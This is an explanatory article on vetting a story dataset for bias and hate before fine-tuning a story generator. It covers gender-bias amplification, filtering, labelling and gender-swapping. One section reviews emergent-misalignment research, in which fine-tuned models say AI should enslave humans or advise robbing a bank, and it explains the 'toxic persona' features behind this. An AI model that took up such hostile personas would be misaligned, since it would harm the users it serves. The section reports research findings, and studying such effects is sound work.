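Training rewards a model for matching the proportions in its data, so a model that had learned perfectly from stories with 60% male heroes should produce 60% male heroes. If its output is more skewed than the data, something else must be contributing. In the photograph study, the exaggeration probably arose partly because the program had to choose one best label for each picture. When a cook is too blurred to identify as a man or a woman, and most cooks in the data are women, "woman" is the best guess every time. Story generators usually sample from the possible outputs instead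 of always choosing the most likely one, so this explanation only partly applies to them.

### A worked example with GPT-2

The best test on stories comes from Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on ROCStories, a collection of 98,161 very short stories about everyday events, written for researchers by paid online workers. They then gave the model 9,796 titles held back from training and compared its stories with the human stories for the same titles. They treated the most-mentioned character as the protagonist and inferred that character's gender from pronouns.

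| | Human stories | GPT-2's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Female protagonist | 3,127 | 2,078 |
| Male protagonist | 4,231 | 3,619 |
| No gender identified | 2,438 | 4,099 |
| Women among protagonists with a gender | 42.5% | 36.5% |

The amplification is |36.5 − 50| − |42.5 − 50| = 13.5 − 7.5 = 6 points. With this many stories, chance would account for a gap of only about 2 points. (The human figure comes from the held-back stories and not from the training stories themselves, but both belong to the same collection.)

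The cause of the 6-point difference is much less clear. Huang and colleagues did not run GPT-2 on the same titles before fine-tuning it. The base model had learned from web pages, where men may well be more prominent than in ROCStories, and fine-tuning may have removed only part of that imbalance. In that case, fine-tuning would have reduced the model's bias, even though the model still wrote about women less often than they appear in ROCStories.

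Another problem is that 42% of GPT-2's stories had a protagonist of no identifiable gender, compared with 25% of the human stories, mostly because the narrator was "I" or "we". That is a difference of 1,661 stories. If 63% of the protagonists in those extra stories were women, the 6-point gap in the share of women would disappear. There is no particular reason to think that the model preferred the first person for women, but counting pronouns can't rule it out.

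Huang and colleagues also looked for exaggerated traits. They replaced the characters' names and pronouns with placeholders and used a program called COMeT to infer what each sentence implies about the protagonist, such as being friendly or wanting money. They then scored the inferences with word lists, some of them from the Wattpad study by Fast and colleagues. The inferences about women were more closely related to appearance than those about men, and this gap was wider in GPT-2's stories than in the human ones. Motives related to risk and death were associated with men in GPT-2's stories, but not with either gender in the human stories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that COMeT may have gender biases of its own, but these biases would affect both sets of stories.

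### How temperature can exaggerate

Huang and colleagues generated their stories at a temperature of 0.7, and that setting can produce exaggeration without any further training. At temperature t, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/t and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability of word i = p_i^(1/t) / Σ_j p_j^(1/t)

At a temperature of t = 1, the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely words to likely ones. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, matching its training data exactly. At t = 0.7, the exponent 1/t is about 1.43. Since 0.6^1.43 is about 0.48 and 0.4^1.43 is about 0.27, the share of "he" becomes 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.27), or 64%. The lower temperature amplifies the skew toward "he" by 4 percentage points without changing the model.

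| Share of "he" in the model's probabilities | At temperature 1 | At 0.7 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 64% | 69% |
| 75% | 75% | 83% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 99% |

If a single choice like this decided each protagonist's gender, a temperature of 0.7 would lower the share of women from 42.5% in the human stories to 39.4%. That drop is about half the gap Huang and colleagues found.

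But the estimate depends on treating all titles alike. If half of the titles suggest a man and have 10% women as protagonists, and the other half suggest a woman and have 75%, the overall share is again 42.5%. At a temperature of 0.7, the male titles become more male and the female titles more female, while the overall share of women rises slightly, to 43.5%. This total shows no exaggeration, so a vetter who measures only the total could miss that the stories have become more stereotyped for both kinds of title.

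Sampling settings can also affect which names a model gives its characters. Suppose a model begins 60% of its stories with one of two men's names, at 30% each, and 40% with one of four women's names, at 10% each. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable names, here the men's, and can move the split from 60/40 to 71/29. Huang and colleagues also allowed only the 40 likeliest words at each step (top-k sampling). This removes rare names, and if those names belong more often to one gender or ethnic group, fewer characters will come from that group.

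### From web pages to a model's output

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) traces one stereotype, the link between gender and occupation, from training data to output in OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo is one of the few model families whose original training data is public.

The researchers collected up to 100,000 documents from the training data for each of 220 occupations and counted how often gendered words such as "she" or "his" appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than 3 million texts about people in these occupations, and counted the texts that used words of only one gender.

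In the base model's texts, women's share was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than in the training data. It fell most in farming, fishing and forestry, by 15.7 points, and rose only in cleaning, by 2.7. Most occupations were already mostly male in the data, so the model mainly exaggerated an existing imbalance.

The other two versions had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In both, women's share was instead higher than in the original data, by 10.5 points for the version trained on example answers and by 27.1 points for the version also trained on comparisons of better and worse answers. The example answers still contained more male than female words, 61% to 39%, but were more balanced than the web pages.

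Women gained least in construction and repair, so the traditional ranking of jobs by gender partly survived. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is a single gender, the average occupation scored 0.25 in the training data, 0.35 in the base model's output, and 0.21 and 0.25 in the tuned versions' output. By this measure, the tuned version with the most women was as unbalanced as the training data, but mostly in favour of women.

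Two features of the method make the numbers less certain. The base model completed sentences while the tuned versions answered requests to describe someone, so the prompts differed as well as the models. The researchers also discarded every text that mentioned both genders or neither, and such texts may be more common for some occupations than others.

Developers who fine-tune a story generator today usually start from an instruction-tuned model. If women appear more often in that model's writing than in its original training data, fine-tuning it on forum stories with mostly male heroes could lower their share again. Comparing the model's output before and after fine-tuning would show this drop, but comparing the fine-tuned output only with the forum stories would not, since the two might match perfectly.

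Thaler and colleagues also tested four sampling settings, including a temperature of 0.7. They report that settings and prompts together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share, and they call the practical effect minimal. But most of the variation comes from the large differences between occupations, so a setting could shift women's share in every occupation and still explain little of it. If women's share typically varied by 20 points around its average, a setting that shifted every occupation by 4 points would explain only about 1% of the variation. The finding therefore rules out a large effect of temperature, but not the modest one expected from the arithmetic of temperature.

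### When prompts and training data don't match

Much apparent exaggeration comes from mismatched comparisons between a model's output and its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) demonstrated this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* using Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from descriptions. They generated pictures of people in 62 occupations and compared them with the training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. At first the program seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalance in the training pictures by 12.57 points.

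The captions, however, differed from the prompts. A prompt might ask for a photo of the face of a mechanic, without mentioning gender. Caption writers tend to mention gender when it is unusual, and 68% of the captions for female mechanics did so, compared with 30% of those for male mechanics. The full set of captions therefore included many that explicitly identified the subject as a woman, which the prompts did not do. When Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer, most of the amplification disappeared.

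| What they compared | Apparent amplification |
|---|---|
| Simple prompts with all captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Simple prompts with captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Simple prompts with the captions most similar to them | 6.76 points |
| Simple prompts with similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 points |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 points |

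The same mistake is easy to make with stories. A dataset might contain 100 stories, each written for a forum prompt about a knight. Twenty of the prompts specify a woman, and all 20 of those stories are about women. The other 80 just say "a knight", and 8 of those stories are about women, so women are 28% of the knights in the dataset. A tester who asks the model for a story about "a knight" and gets women 10% of the time will calculate an amplification of |10 − 50| − |28 − 50| = 18 points. But people given that same prompt also wrote about women 10% of the time, so the model has not exaggerated the bias in their stories.

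The size of the effect may be quite different for text than for pictures, but the remedy should work for both. Huang and colleagues had in effect already used it by giving the model the same titles as the human writers, so their 6-point result is better evidence than a comparison with made-up prompts would be. The problem is more likely to affect the figures from Thaler and colleagues, because their short prompts, such as "The [occupation] enjoys", are unlike most sentences on the web.

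A model that only repeats the imbalance in its training stories can still do harm. Most people who ask for a story about a knight don't specify a gender, so they will get nine men for every woman. The distinction between repeating and amplifying matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Changing the stories should help if they cause the imbalance, but if the cause is the temperature or the base model, a developer could edit the dataset for months and see little improvement.

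### Hostility outside the stories

The claim that hostility can spread from training data to unrelated tasks comes from research on emergent misalignment. Misaligned answers include those that express a wish to harm or control people or that encourage crime. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in such answers that is caused by fine-tuning and isn't just a loss of ability. Both the prompts and the content of the answers must be outside the subject of the training data. By this definition, a story generator would be showing emergent misalignment if it told a bored user to hurt somebody, but not if it wrote a bloodthirsty warlord on request.

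In the best-known case, researchers fine-tuned a model on computer code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to say that AI should enslave humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write thousands of wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4o on them. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained only on the bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

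To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a program that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each active on a certain kind of text. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it, the normal model gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it, the misaligned models gave fewer. Their explanation is that the model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during its original training, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious speakers because they are the sort of people who would give it.

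Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, Wang and colleagues describe four in terms of fiction: sarcasm in fan fiction, conflict in fan fiction, mixed narration, and understatement in stories. These features only show what kind of text the model associates with misaligned behaviour. They don't show whether more training on that text, for example on stories about villains, causes the behaviour, and it took another year for someone to test this.

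### Villains written by people and by models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four freely available models. The models' training data isn't public, so they searched a million web pages from an open collection for the texts on which the features were most active. These included fan-site descriptions of dark fictional characters, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

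For each of three models, the researchers then fine-tuned on up to 1,000 of the pages they had found. A language model wrote a matching user prompt for each page, and GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the text while keeping its content and tone. To test the result, the researchers asked 8 open questions 30 times each and had a model grade the 240 answers.

The human-written texts did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Google's Gemma 3 27B had the highest rate of misaligned answers, at 4.58% (11 of 240), and 32% of its answers were incoherent. Llama 3.1 8B never went above 1.67%, but more than half of its answers were incoherent in every run.

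The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer, using each page only as inspiration. These pairs had a stronger effect. Gemma 3 reached 10.42%, or 25 answers, with under 10% of answers incoherent. The smaller Gemma 2 reached 10.83% when trained on pairs inspired by the pages the researchers had found for Gemma 3.

| Training data for Gemma 3 | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
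|---|---|---|
| Human-written villain and domination texts, cleaned up | up to 4.58% | 32% |
| Model-written pairs inspired by those texts | up to 10.42% | 10% |
| Bad medical advice written by a model | 35% | 5% |

The difference between the first two rows is a little smaller than it looks, because only reasonably coherent answers could count as misaligned, and a model that produces a lot of nonsense gives fewer of them. Among coherent answers, the rates are about 7% for the human texts and 12% for the model-written pairs, though this difference is based on only a few dozen answers.

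The subject of the texts also mattered. When Vetter and colleagues made model-written pairs from randomly chosen web pages, Gemma 3 reached only 3.96%. The villains therefore contributed to the effect, but they had much less effect when the model was fine-tuned on the original texts. Vetter and colleagues can't say whether this difference came from the question-and-answer form or the style of model-written text. They suggest that the pairs may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than teach the model a new one.

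OpenAI found similar results with human-written data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real insecure code, wrong mathematics and faulty answers from public sources. Some models scored as misaligned, but those models also produced a lot of nonsense. Once the researchers excluded incoherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. They don't rule out a stronger effect from more clearly malicious human writing, and none of their datasets was fiction.

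Neither study used forum stories, and the web pages in the first were mainly blogs, opinion pieces and character descriptions. Still, the available evidence suggests that a dataset of human-written stories with some vicious characters is unlikely to make a model hostile to its users. It is more likely to make the model worse at answering ordinary questions, which may not matter much in a story generator.

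### When a model rewrites the stories

Before training on stories, some developers have a language model tidy the prose, invent a prompt for each story, or turn the material into questions and answers. The results from Vetter and colleagues suggest that this step deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, but the kind of rewriting seems to matter.

When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make minimal changes to four of their human datasets, many of them barely noticeable, the resulting models produced less nonsense and fewer misaligned answers. The other study found model-written text more dangerous, but its pairs were new texts based on pages about cruelty and control, whereas GPT-4o's edits kept the original answers, most of which weren't malicious.

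The riskiest training text is probably advice given by a villain. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in the voice of an evil character. Two models fine-tuned on these answers became much more misaligned than models fine-tuned on merely wrong advice, and did as well as before on a general knowledge test. Without a story around the character, the model learns to speak as the villain whenever anyone asks it something.

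If a warlord in a story calls the people across the river vermin, a developer could pair his speech with the prompt "Write a scene in which a warlord addresses his soldiers". The speech then remains something that a character says in a scene. If a rewriting model instead turned it into a question about how to treat foreigners and an answer in the warlord's voice, the hatred would become the assistant's own reply. The first format may be safer, which would fit what the three studies found, but this is a guess because nobody seems to have compared the two directly on the same stories. The first format also needs no conversion, because WritingPrompts already comes as prompts and stories.

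The effect also depends on the share of bad material. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples and saw misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when 5% of the examples were bad. A forum dataset that was about 1% hateful would be well below all of these levels, but these thresholds come from health advice and code and may not carry over to fiction.

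Researchers still disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and reports that stopping training early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. Vetter and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning on bad advice in all four of their models, which had at most 27 billion parameters. Su and colleagues got almost no misalignment from wrong advice with Llama 3.1 8B, which gave misaligned answers 23 to 27% of the time in Vetter and colleagues' experiments. The training data, judges and definitions all differed, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that reported rates depend on such choices.

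They also disagree about the cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona. They found that prompts produced more malicious answers the closer they were to the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. If this also holds for fiction, a model fine-tuned on hostile stories would be more likely to turn hostile in response to requests that resemble those stories, such as roleplay or a question put to a character, than in response to a request for help with a spreadsheet.

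## Deciding which stories to remove, label or rewrite

By this stage the vetter has gender ratios for the whole collection and some stories that readers have labelled "endorses", "depicts" or "unclear". A developer can delete the particular stories that contain hate speech, or only the worst passages in them. Stereotypes are spread across the whole collection, so the developer has to change the mix of stories or their wording. The developer can also leave a story unchanged and attach a label, so that the model learns when such content is appropriate.

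### Removing whole stories

Deleting a story that endorses hate is the easiest and most reliable remedy. The model can't learn from a story it isn't trained on, nobody has to edit anything, and losing one story matters little in a dataset the size of WritingPrompts. Even deleting every story that the first tool flagged in the earlier worked example would remove only 6% of the dataset, which would probably not hurt the model's writing. However, most of the deleted stories would be harmless, and they would not be a random sample of the dataset.

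The best evidence on what word-list filters discard comes from C4, a collection of web pages that Google built for training language models. Its makers deleted every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. The list was first compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting those words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compares C4 with a copy made without this step. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31% were in groups of largely sexual pages. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

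The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some informal pages full of swearing as African American English, which would exaggerate the gap. If 1% of the stories in a dataset were in African American English, filtering at the same rates would reduce their share to about 0.6%.

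The filter was more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientations than pages that mentioned any of the other identity terms the researchers checked. They read 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or not sexual. Most of this small sample was therefore text the filter was meant to catch, but the filter also removed pages about same-sex marriage and dating.

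Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on web pages that mention real people. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier called profanity-check removed 0.89% and 0.21%, and Perspective API removed 0.13% and 0.11%, so the size of the gap depends on the filter. Some of these deletions were probably justified, since women are frequent targets of abuse online. The most commonly removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor, which suggests that much of the difference came from sexual content.

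### Why "quality" filters are no substitute

A filter for good writing can increase the proportion of text flagged as harmful, though developers sometimes hope it will remove hate as a side effect. In the method used for GPT-3, a classifier learns to tell books, Wikipedia and popular web pages from random web pages, and the developer keeps the texts that resemble the first group. Stranisci and Hardmeier built two such filters. The stricter one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that the other tools had flagged as harmful, so deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones.

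These filters also give higher scores to writing from some social groups. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest (doubling the local home values added one percentage point to the average score), but they added up to large differences between rich urban areas and poor rural ones.

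Two of their smaller findings may matter more for stories. Opinion pieces containing words such as "I" or "you" scored about five points lower, so the filter may also give lower scores to stories from a forum where many narrators say "I". It also scored self-published novels higher than poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize. The filter measures how much a text resembles its reference collection, so there is no reason to expect it to identify well-written fiction, let alone morally decent fiction.

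### Why fan fiction is especially exposed

A fan-fiction collection with many gay and transgender characters has several of these problems at once. Its writers often use the words "gay" and "trans" simply to say who the characters are. Many of the stories are romances, so they contain words on lists of obscenities. When a plot deals with homophobia, a bully may use a slur, and other characters may use the same word among themselves as a joke.

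A filter that deletes a story for a single listed word removes long stories more often than short ones. If listed words turn up at random, on average once in every 5,000 words, the chance that a story of n words contains none is about e^(−n/5000). The filter would then remove 14% of stories the length of an average WritingPrompts story, but 80% of stories with 8,000 words, which are common on AO3.

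A developer could therefore end up with a clean-looking dataset in which nearly everyone is straight. This inference is based on web pages, and it is weaker for transgender characters because the strongest result for C4 concerned sexual orientation. AO3 authors can mark whether a romance is between two men, two women or a man and a woman, so the vetter can easily check by comparing the removal rates for each. If the filter removes romances between men three times as often as those between a man and a woman, a person should read a sample of the removed stories before the deletion becomes final.

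### Removing only the worst passages

A developer can cut the hateful speech from a good story and keep the rest, but the cut often leaves later lines without context. Suppose a warlord calls the people across the river vermin, and his daughter answers, "My mother was born there." If his words are deleted, her reply has nothing to respond to. A model fine-tuned on thousands of such gaps would learn that characters make remarks for no reason.

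A neater option is to leave the words of the warlord's speech out of the sum of log probabilities that the training program maximises. The model still processes the speech as context, so it learns how the daughter answers, but it isn't trained directly to produce the speech. This takes almost no extra work once someone has marked the passage. It won't help with the refugee story, which has no hateful passage to mark.

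*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers some support for removing only parts of a story. The researchers found it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions when they had removed individual medical tokens from its training data than when they had removed whole documents. But they explain that hate speech may be different, because a model can tell medical words it has rarely seen from ordinary ones, whereas toxic sentences consist mostly of words it also knows from harmless text.

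### Keeping stories but labelling them

A label gives the model a description of the story that follows. In a dataset like WritingPrompts, the developer could add a line to the prompt, such as "Contains a bigoted character, whom the story condemns". After training, the writing tool adds the label for the kind of story the user wants. Labeling suits stories that depict hate, because the developer can keep stories that explore racism as a novel might, without making racist dialogue equally likely in a story about a picnic.

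*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of label during pre-training, the original training that produces a base model. One was a toxicity score from Perspective API, and the other was a description in words of whether the text was toxic. When the models were asked for non-toxic text on prompts from TOXIGEN, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 22.0 with the scores and 19.0 with the words, compared with 41.4 for a model trained on clean text without labels. On a second set of prompts the labels made little difference, with averages of 28.3 and 30.1 compared with 31.2. How much labels help may therefore depend on what users ask for.

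Labels can reproduce the errors of the person or classifier that assigned them. If a classifier marks stories with gay characters as toxic too often, a user who asks for a non-toxic story will get fewer gay characters, even though the developer deleted nothing. It is better to delete stories that endorse hate than to label them, because a label would give users an easy way to request more.

### Rebalancing the sample

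Rebalancing changes how often the model sees each kind of story and leaves every sentence as the author wrote it. It is the least invasive remedy for a stereotype, but the mix of stories has to change more than one might expect.

A hypothetical dataset has 10,000 stories about heroines, 2,600 of which have a helpless heroine, and 10,000 about heroes, 1,500 of which have a helpless hero. To cut the share of helpless heroines from 26% to 15%, the developer has to delete 1,294 of their stories, which leaves 1,306 out of 8,706. To keep the numbers of heroines and heroes equal, the developer also deletes 1,294 randomly chosen stories about heroes. Correcting this one trait removes 13% of the dataset. Correcting five traits this way could remove far more, unless the same stories are responsible for several of them.

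Adding more stories about women would be easier, but it would correct only the number of heroines. If a quarter of the new heroines are also helpless, the model trains on more examples of helpless women. The developer should rebalance after any filtering by votes, because filtering may shift the ratios again. Someone should also read a few of the stories marked for deletion, because word counts don't capture the plot.

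### Swapping the genders

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with the genders swapped. A program turns "The princess waited in the tower for her prince" into "The prince waited in the tower for his princess", and the model trains on both. If women weep 170 times in the original stories and men weep 100 times, each group weeps 270 times in the combined dataset, provided every story is swapped perfectly. The combined dataset then links weeping equally to women and men, and it still contains every original story.

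Swapping gendered words can break a story whose plot depends on gender. A program that swaps pronouns and nouns but not names would turn "Because the army took no women, Mara cut her hair and enlisted as Martin" into "Because the army took no men, Mara cut his hair and enlisted as Martin." Mara is now a man who takes a man's name to join an army that bars men. Swapping the names would fix this sentence but not a larger problem. If the original story is about how the world treats women, the copy is about a world that treats men that way, and it loses what the author had to say about the real world.

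Chance, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?*, tested the method on 278 fairy tales from many cultures, which come with 10,580 questions for schoolchildren. They compared a fixed list of word pairs, a full rewrite by GPT-3.5, and a list that GPT-3.5 extended whenever it met a new word. The full rewrites read well, but GPT-3.5 often failed to turn "father" into "mother", treated "pink" and "angel" as gendered words, and in one case added a stereotype by keeping a heroine at home when the original hero had gone to war. The extended list was more accurate, but it once treated "didn", a fragment of "didn't", as a male word and supplied "dida" as the female form.

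Chance and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, T5, to answer the questions, and scored the overlap between its answers and the correct ones.

| Training data | Score on original tales | Score on tales swapped with the fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Original tales | 65.29 | 64.38 |
| Swapped tales | 64.56 | 64.80 |
| Half original, half swapped | 65.04 | 65.07 |

With the mixed data, the model did equally well on both kinds of tale. But the gap had been less than one point, and none of these overall improvements was statistically significant. The test also doesn't measure whether a model can write a story about an unconventional princess, only whether it can understand one.

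Chance and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new stories based on 30 original passages and their swapped versions. A single annotator scored the stories based on swapped passages 5.67 out of 6 and the others 4.93, and found more about personality and less about looks in the first group. This is encouraging, but nobody fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so the comparison shows that an unconventional example in the prompt can help, not whether thousands of them in the training data would.

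For a story generator, it is probably best to swap genders only in some stories. A program can swap them in stories where gender plays no part in the plot, and a person can check a sample for nonsense. Stories about pregnancy, sexism or disguise should stay as they are.

### Neutral words and softer language

Another kind of rewriting removes gender instead of swapping it. In *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral terms, such as "fireman" and "fire fighter". They used the pairs to replace gendered terms in a small collection of news, web pages and Wikipedia articles, and in one version they also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They then fine-tuned three small models on the rewritten text.

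All three models improved on a test of how often a model gives stereotyped sentences a higher probability than their opposites, where 50% means no preference. RoBERTa went from 60% to 49% at best, Phi-1.5 from 56% to 51% and GPT-2 from 57% to 54%. On a second test, based on sentences from Reddit, every fine-tuned version of Phi-1.5 was more biased than the original. Bartl and Leavy compared the fine-tuned models only with the original ones, not with models fine-tuned on the unchanged texts. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on news and encyclopedia articles rather than from replacing words such as "firemen" in them.

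Gendered nouns are worth changing in a story if the character's gender doesn't matter, but replacing "he" and "she" with "they" can make the action unclear. For example, "She struck him and he fell" becomes "They struck them and they fell", and the reader can no longer tell who fell.

Rewriting can also target hateful language. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword hateful statements while a second, smaller model, trained on the hateful originals, showed which words to avoid. They generated several versions of each text and kept the one that best combined a low Detoxify score with closeness to the original meaning. They then fine-tuned other models on the reworded texts and had each one continue prompts from TOXIGEN 25 times. The chance that at least one continuation was toxic was 54% for the original GPT2-XL and 18% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning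 on texts that a model had simply been asked to reword, without the second model, lowered the chance only to 48%.

However, the variety of word pairs in the output fell by about half, and Shao and colleagues warn that the method can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity. These losses might be acceptable in a chatbot, but the qualities lost are much of the purpose of a story generator. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, since Detoxify helped choose the rewrites and then scored the results.

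The method would do the most damage to stories that depict hatred in order to condemn it. If a rewriting program turns the warlord's speech into a remark that the people across the river have different customs, his daughter's anger makes no sense and the story's criticism of hatred is lost. The program would change little in the refugee story, because that story favours hatred in polite language.

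### Do convincing villains need hateful training data?

The usual argument for keeping hateful content is that fiction needs villains, and that a model trained on nice stories will write weak villains. The main evidence comes from *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which had leading chatbots play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, in scenes adapted from novels. A language model then checked each performance for inconsistencies with the character. Scores started at 5, fell for inconsistencies and rose slightly for longer dialogue.

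| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed heroes and egoists, so the models already struggled to portray characters who were selfish but not evil. In one scene, two scheming rulers were supposed to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and shove each other, while GLM-4.6, which played villains best in the test, wrote a tense conversation full of hints.

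Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weak portrayals of villains to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and helpful. This is plausible, and Claude models, known for strong safety training, did rank low. But the researchers only tested finished models and never compared one before and after safety training. Villains also make up only 2.6% of the collection the characters came from, so models may have had less practice playing them. The results for individual traits don't fully fit the explanation either. The judge deducted about as much for loyalty in paragons (3.43) as for manipulativeness in egoists (3.42), and no safety training discourages loyalty. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may play villains better.

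Even if the explanation is right, it isn't a reason to keep hate speech in the training data. Among the villains' traits, the models did worst with hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, none of which involves contempt for a group. Their typical mistake was to replace cunning with crude aggression, which more slurs in the training data would be unlikely to fix. They seem to lack stories about clever liars, which a hate speech filter should not remove, although a filter for general toxicity might.

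A story about racism needs a convincing racist character. Stories that depict hate without endorsing it can provide examples of such characters and show the consequences of what they say. The need for convincing villains is therefore a good reason to keep these stories, but not stories that agree with the villain.

### Does toxic data make a model easier to clean up?

In their study of labels, Li and colleagues mainly tested the claim that training on toxic data can make a model less toxic in the end. They trained small models from scratch on clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The most effective was steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the activity the other way while the model writes. The table shows average toxicity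 on prompts from TOXIGEN.

| Treatment after pre-training | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic content | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Their explanation is that a model that has seen little toxic text stores toxicity mixed up with other ideas, so suppressing it damages them too. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more separately, and steering can target it. The benefit was greatest at about 10% and shrank beyond that. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

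This probably doesn't carry over to fine-tuning on stories. Li and colleagues added the toxic text during pre-training, while the model's concepts were still forming, and detoxified the model afterwards. A developer who fine-tunes an existing model starts with one that has very likely already been trained on plenty of abuse from the web, and adds the hateful stories at the end, when they may do more harm. Bartl and Leavy cite research in which biases in fine-tuning data influenced a model's behaviour more than biases in its pre-training data did.

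The first row of the table, in which toxic data made the output worse, applies to a developer who fine-tunes on unscreened stories and releases the model without further treatment. A developer who plans to add steering later could test whether including some hateful stories helps, but would need a much better reason than this study to start with them.

### Choosing by intended use

A children's tool can do without many harmless stories, because a small, well-chosen collection is enough. FairyTailor eventually used hand-picked books for this reason. A general writing aid has to serve a novelist writing about segregation as well as a teenager writing about dragons, so labelling stories is worth the extra work. Filters for general toxicity are nearly useless for adult fiction, because they would remove much of what the tool is meant to write. Stories that endorse hate are the only kind that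 no tool needs. The recommendations in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, and no one seems to have tested them together on a story dataset.

| Decision | Children's story tool | General writing aid | Adult fiction tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that endorse hate | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Stories that depict hate | Remove, except gentle stories about prejudice that a person has approved | Keep and label; leave the worst speeches out of the training objective | Keep and label |
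| Stories labelled "unclear" | Remove | Ask another reader; remove if still unclear | Ask another reader; keep and label if still unclear |
| Sex, gore and swearing without hate | Remove | Label | Keep and label, after a separate legal check |
| Gender stereotypes | Choose a balanced set by hand; add swapped copies that a person has checked | Rebalance; swap only where gender doesn't affect the plot | Rebalance within each genre |
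| Automatic softening of language | Only if an editor reads every result | Avoid | Avoid |
| Check before deleting | Do gay, Black and disabled characters still appear? | Are removal rates similar across dialects and groups? | Are removal rates similar for gay and straight romances? |

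## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

The vetter has to test the finished model as well as its data, because screening the stories can't fully predict what a model trained on them will write. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 7B, a newer model in the OLMo family, write short narratives about people in 15 occupations at four stages of its training. Fine-tuning on example answers multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. Yet those answers had a surplus of only 7.7% in female words, and they linked most of the 15 occupations with men. Someone who checked only how the data portrayed those occupations would probably have expected more men in the output.

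### The same prompts for people and both models

The tester collects stories written for the same prompts by the base model, the fine-tuned model and people. Comparing these stories can show both the effect of fine-tuning and any bias amplification.

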